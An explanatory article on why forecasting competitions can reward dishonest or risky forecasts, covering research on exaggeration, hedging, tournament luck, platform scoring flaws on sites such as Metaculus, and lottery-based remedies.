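If the rivals honestly forecast 60%, any higher forecast, even 61%, wins whenever the event happens. An entrant who expects the rivals to exaggerate too has to exaggerate more. If all three forecast 100%, each again has a one-in-three chance of winning, and any of them could raise it to 40% with a lower forecast, which wins if the event does not happen.

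The best forecaster may have no chance of winning with an honest forecast. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it does not. Alice can win only by changing her forecast to something near 0% or 100%.

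Some entrants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest on American college basketball, and *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes his account of his method. He modelled the probability of each result and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five prize. The contest allowed two entries per person, which makes the problem worse. In the 60% example, an entrant who submitted both 0% and 100% would be certain to win.

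### Adding more questions

Now suppose there is one rival, equally skilled, and the contest includes other questions with a true probability of 50%. On each of these, one of the two says 45% and the other 55%, so chance puts one of them ahead by 0.1. Both believe 60% on the original question, and the rival says so. These are the other entrant's chances of winning:

| Other questions | Says 60% | Says 61% | Says 100% |
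|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 52.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 50.8% | 42% |

If the contest has only two other questions, forecasting 100% is already worse than forecasting honestly, because the large loss if the event doesn't happen is hard to make up. Forecasting 61% still helps, but only by breaking exact ties, which are rare in real contests.

Extra questions reduce the incentive to exaggerate because the two entrants disagree on them. If the rival's forecasts were identical to an entrant's honest ones, the entrant could exaggerate on one question in a hundred and still win 60% of the time. The questions must also be separate. Frongillo and colleagues count 2,278 events in the basketball contest, one for every possible pairing of 68 teams, but a knockout between 68 teams has only 67 games.

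### Gambling from behind and hedging from ahead

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that when two forecasters each care partly about their score and partly about beating the other, they should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. It also shows how a decision maker who knows this can correct the forecasts.

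Exaggeration does not always harm the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model, also by Lichtendahl and co-workers, in which a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are exaggerated than when they are honest. Averages of honest forecasts tend to be too cautious when each person has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining honest forecasts already correct for this caution.

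A forecaster who is ahead has the opposite temptation. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls leading the York mathematics department's contest on the 2010 football World Cup with a few games to go. To protect the lead, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities, which turned out to be almost identical to the bookmakers'. The colleague in second place had been copying the bookmakers all along, so the gap between the two colleagues' scores could hardly change.

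Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that the temptation to forecast dishonestly can persist however many questions there are. In their example, one expert knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. The others score 0.25 on every question, where lower is better. An honest expert scores 0.01 when the likelier outcome occurs and 0.81 when it doesn't, and so beats the others if the less likely outcome occurs on fewer than 30% of the questions. An expert who says 70% and 30% instead scores 0.09 or 0.49, and stays ahead as long as the less likely outcome occurs on fewer than 40%.

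This refutes the common belief that a long enough contest makes everyone honest. But the expert gains very little from dishonesty, since an honest expert wins about 99.9% of the time with 32 questions. The main loser is an organiser who wanted the forecasts themselves and receives 70% for an event the expert knows to be 90% likely.

Monroe and colleagues also proved that two forecasters of similar ability, each unsure what the other will say, should both be roughly honest, and more honest as questions are added. With more than two forecasters, the researchers expect exaggeration to return, because each forecaster has to beat the best of the others. They suggest that organisers show less on the leaderboard, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to distort their forecasts.

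### How often the best forecaster wins

Even when nobody tries to game a contest, the winner may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions. The most accurate entrant knew every true probability, and the least accurate missed each one by 30 percentage points, too high or too low at random. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won.

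His explanation is easiest to follow if every event has a true probability of 50%. These are the totals over 100 questions, where lower is better:

| Entrant says | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance of beating a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 25 | 0 | – |
| 40% or 60% at random | 26 | 0.98 | About 15% |
| 30% or 70% at random | 29 | 1.83 | About 1% |

The perfect forecaster scores 25 whatever happens. The others usually do worse, but there are hundreds of them, and Aldous expects the luckiest to beat that with a score of about 23. Their errors have the same effect as the deliberate gamble in the 60% example.

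Accuracy matters much more in a contest between two people. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who misses by 10 points beats one who misses by 15 about 78% of the time. The paradox also weakens when nobody is close to perfect. When the best entrant in the simulation missed by 10 or 15 points, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though by less than one might expect.

Aldous acknowledges that the model makes an important unrealistic assumption, that entrants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them stand out by luck. The Good Judgment Project's elite teams kept doing well after their selection, which is evidence that high scores over many questions do reflect skill.

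MacKay's rule of thumb for a single contest is that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 points, luck can plausibly explain a gap of up to 0.02 between their average scores after 100 questions. MacKay won the 2010 contest by 0.002, a tenth of that gap.

### Forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined how three forecasting sites rewarded their users: Good Judgment Open, Metaculus and CSET-Foretell, run by a research centre at Georgetown University. They simulated a contest with five numerical questions, 30 ordinary entrants and one who knew the true distribution of every answer. This entrant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast and 17.3% when distorting two. The gain from distorting a single forecast became much smaller after about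 ten questions.

Forecasters who only want a good score can also have bad incentives. If a site ranks users by their average Brier score, a user who averages 0.09 can protect that average by skipping every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even when they know the probability exactly. For an event with a 20% chance, a perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.16, which is worse than 0.09.

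Sites can instead add up how much each user beats the others by, but this rewards copying. Suppose two users forecast 40% and 80%. If the event happens, their scores average 0.20, and a third user who copies their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it does not happen, their scores average 0.40 and the copier scores 0.36. The copier beats their average score by 0.04 either way, without knowing anything about the question.

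The most serious flaw concerned timing. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged a user's daily scores up to the day the question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". A user who says $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a score of

$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

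The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only a twenty-sixth of it if it does not. The best choice of $p$ is therefore 74%, which gives an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for an honest 10%. Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they had pointed out the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. The flaw may have contributed to some of that tournament's evidence for pushing combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, though Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect is small.

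Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. One of the top ten Metaculus forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she commented less after realising it was better not to share. Six of the top ten commented on 12% or fewer of the questions they forecast.

Metaculus has since changed several of its rules. It used to base prizes on the exponential of each person's total score, and a single user sometimes took more than 90% of the money, according to Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Since March 2024, each person's share of the prize money has been proportional to the square of their total score. The total is the sum of their Peer scores, which measure how far a forecaster beats the other entrants' average on each question. Applied to past contests, the change would have cut the top forecaster's average share from 41% to 21%, according to Sylvain's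 *New Tournament Scoring*.

Dividing the prize pool by squared total scores still favours risk. A forecaster who is sure of a total of 100 has a claim of 10,000 on the pool. One who gambles, with equal chances of ending on 0 or 200, has an average claim of 20,000. For someone with a total of 1,000, a gamble of 100 either way raises the average claim by only 1%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* accordingly calls the method "essentially proper" only for contests with enough independent questions. In autumn 2025 one of its contests had 364 questions, while another offered $1,000 for a single question.

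Anyone with a negative total receives nothing, so a forecaster who is far behind has no prize money to lose. Manifold, a site where people bet on events, describes the same problem in *Trading tournament payouts* and proposes adjusting winnings for how widely and how long a trader took part.

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many questions to prevent copying. It also scores the days after an early resolution as zero, so each day has a fixed weight, which removes the timing flaw. The Metaculus Cup has set aside part of its prize money for the ten best comments to encourage forecasters to share information. Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus rank only the forecasts standing on 17 January in their 2026 contest, so nobody can later change a forecast in response to their ranking.

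### Lotteries and other remedies

The simplest way to reward honest forecasts is to pay everyone in proportion to their score. But a single large prize attracts more attention, as the $1 million Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings did, and one payment is easier to make than hundreds. Metaculus tried proportional shares on its past contests and found that everybody received a tiny amount.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty the strictly best choice unless it involves some randomness. Their solution is a lottery whose odds rise with accuracy. It adapts a payment scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, that compares each forecaster with the average of the others. With $n$ entrants, entrant $i$ wins with probability

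$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 minus the entrant's Brier score and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average of the others' $R$. In the 60% example, an honest third entrant still has a one-in-three chance. Saying 100% gives a 38.7% chance if the event happens and 12% if it does not, or 28% overall, so exaggeration no longer pays.

The drawback of this lottery is that the best forecaster usually loses. With $n$ entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. In a second version, each question has its own lottery for one point, and the entrant with the most points takes the prize. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win.

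The lottery may need a very large number of questions. With 100 entrants, a formula from Frongillo and colleagues shows that about 444,000 questions would be enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a winner whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. If everyone were honest, about 1,500 would be enough when choosing the highest score. Both figures are upper limits, but Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number the lottery needs must grow slightly faster than the number of entrants. They propose instead drawing one winner with odds that rise smoothly with total score. This method allows slight dishonesty, and the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants.

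Organisers have rarely used these lotteries. A lottery also cannot remove the prestige of a high rank. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous if entrants care more about prestige than money.

MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance so that leaders cannot hedge and trailing players cannot gamble in the last few games, though this stops forecasters from using later news. After 2014 the York department switched to the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Some players still wrongly put all their probability on one outcome at the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

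### Contests over thousands of series

Entrants who forecast quantities have a similar reason to differ from their rivals. Witkowski and colleagues consider an outcome equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If three people all forecast 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one forecasts 0.49 instead, that person is closest and wins whenever the outcome is below 0.495, which is nearly half the time. Sempere noted in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that, in an election contest that paid only first place, a close race in Georgia might be the most likely result, but a more extreme forecast could offer a better chance of winning because most rivals would forecast near the middle.

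Random gambles on individual forecasts mostly cancel out over many unrelated series. Suppose an entrant shifts each forecast at random, which raises the expected error by 1% and makes the result on any one series vary by 20% either way. Over 100,000 independent series, the average varies by only 20% ÷ √100,000, or about 0.06%, so the entrant is almost certain to end up about 1% worse. A contest like M4, with 100,000 series, therefore gives little reward for taking separate risks on each one.

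A risk that affects every series at once does not cancel out across them. Multiplying all M5 forecasts by 1.03 is in effect a single bet that Walmart will have a good month. If many teams have similar models, a team that makes this bet will stand out when sales are strong, much like the third entrant who forecasts 100%. M5 was especially vulnerable to such bets because eleven of its twelve scoring levels were totals and it paid only the top five of 5,507 teams.

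M5 participants did multiply their forecasts this way, but it seems they did so mostly because it had improved their leaderboard scores. Nobody has shown that they were gambling for a prize. It is also unclear whether prizes made M6's better teams overconfident. Prizes for the top places would encourage overconfidence, but students in laboratory experiments are overconfident too.
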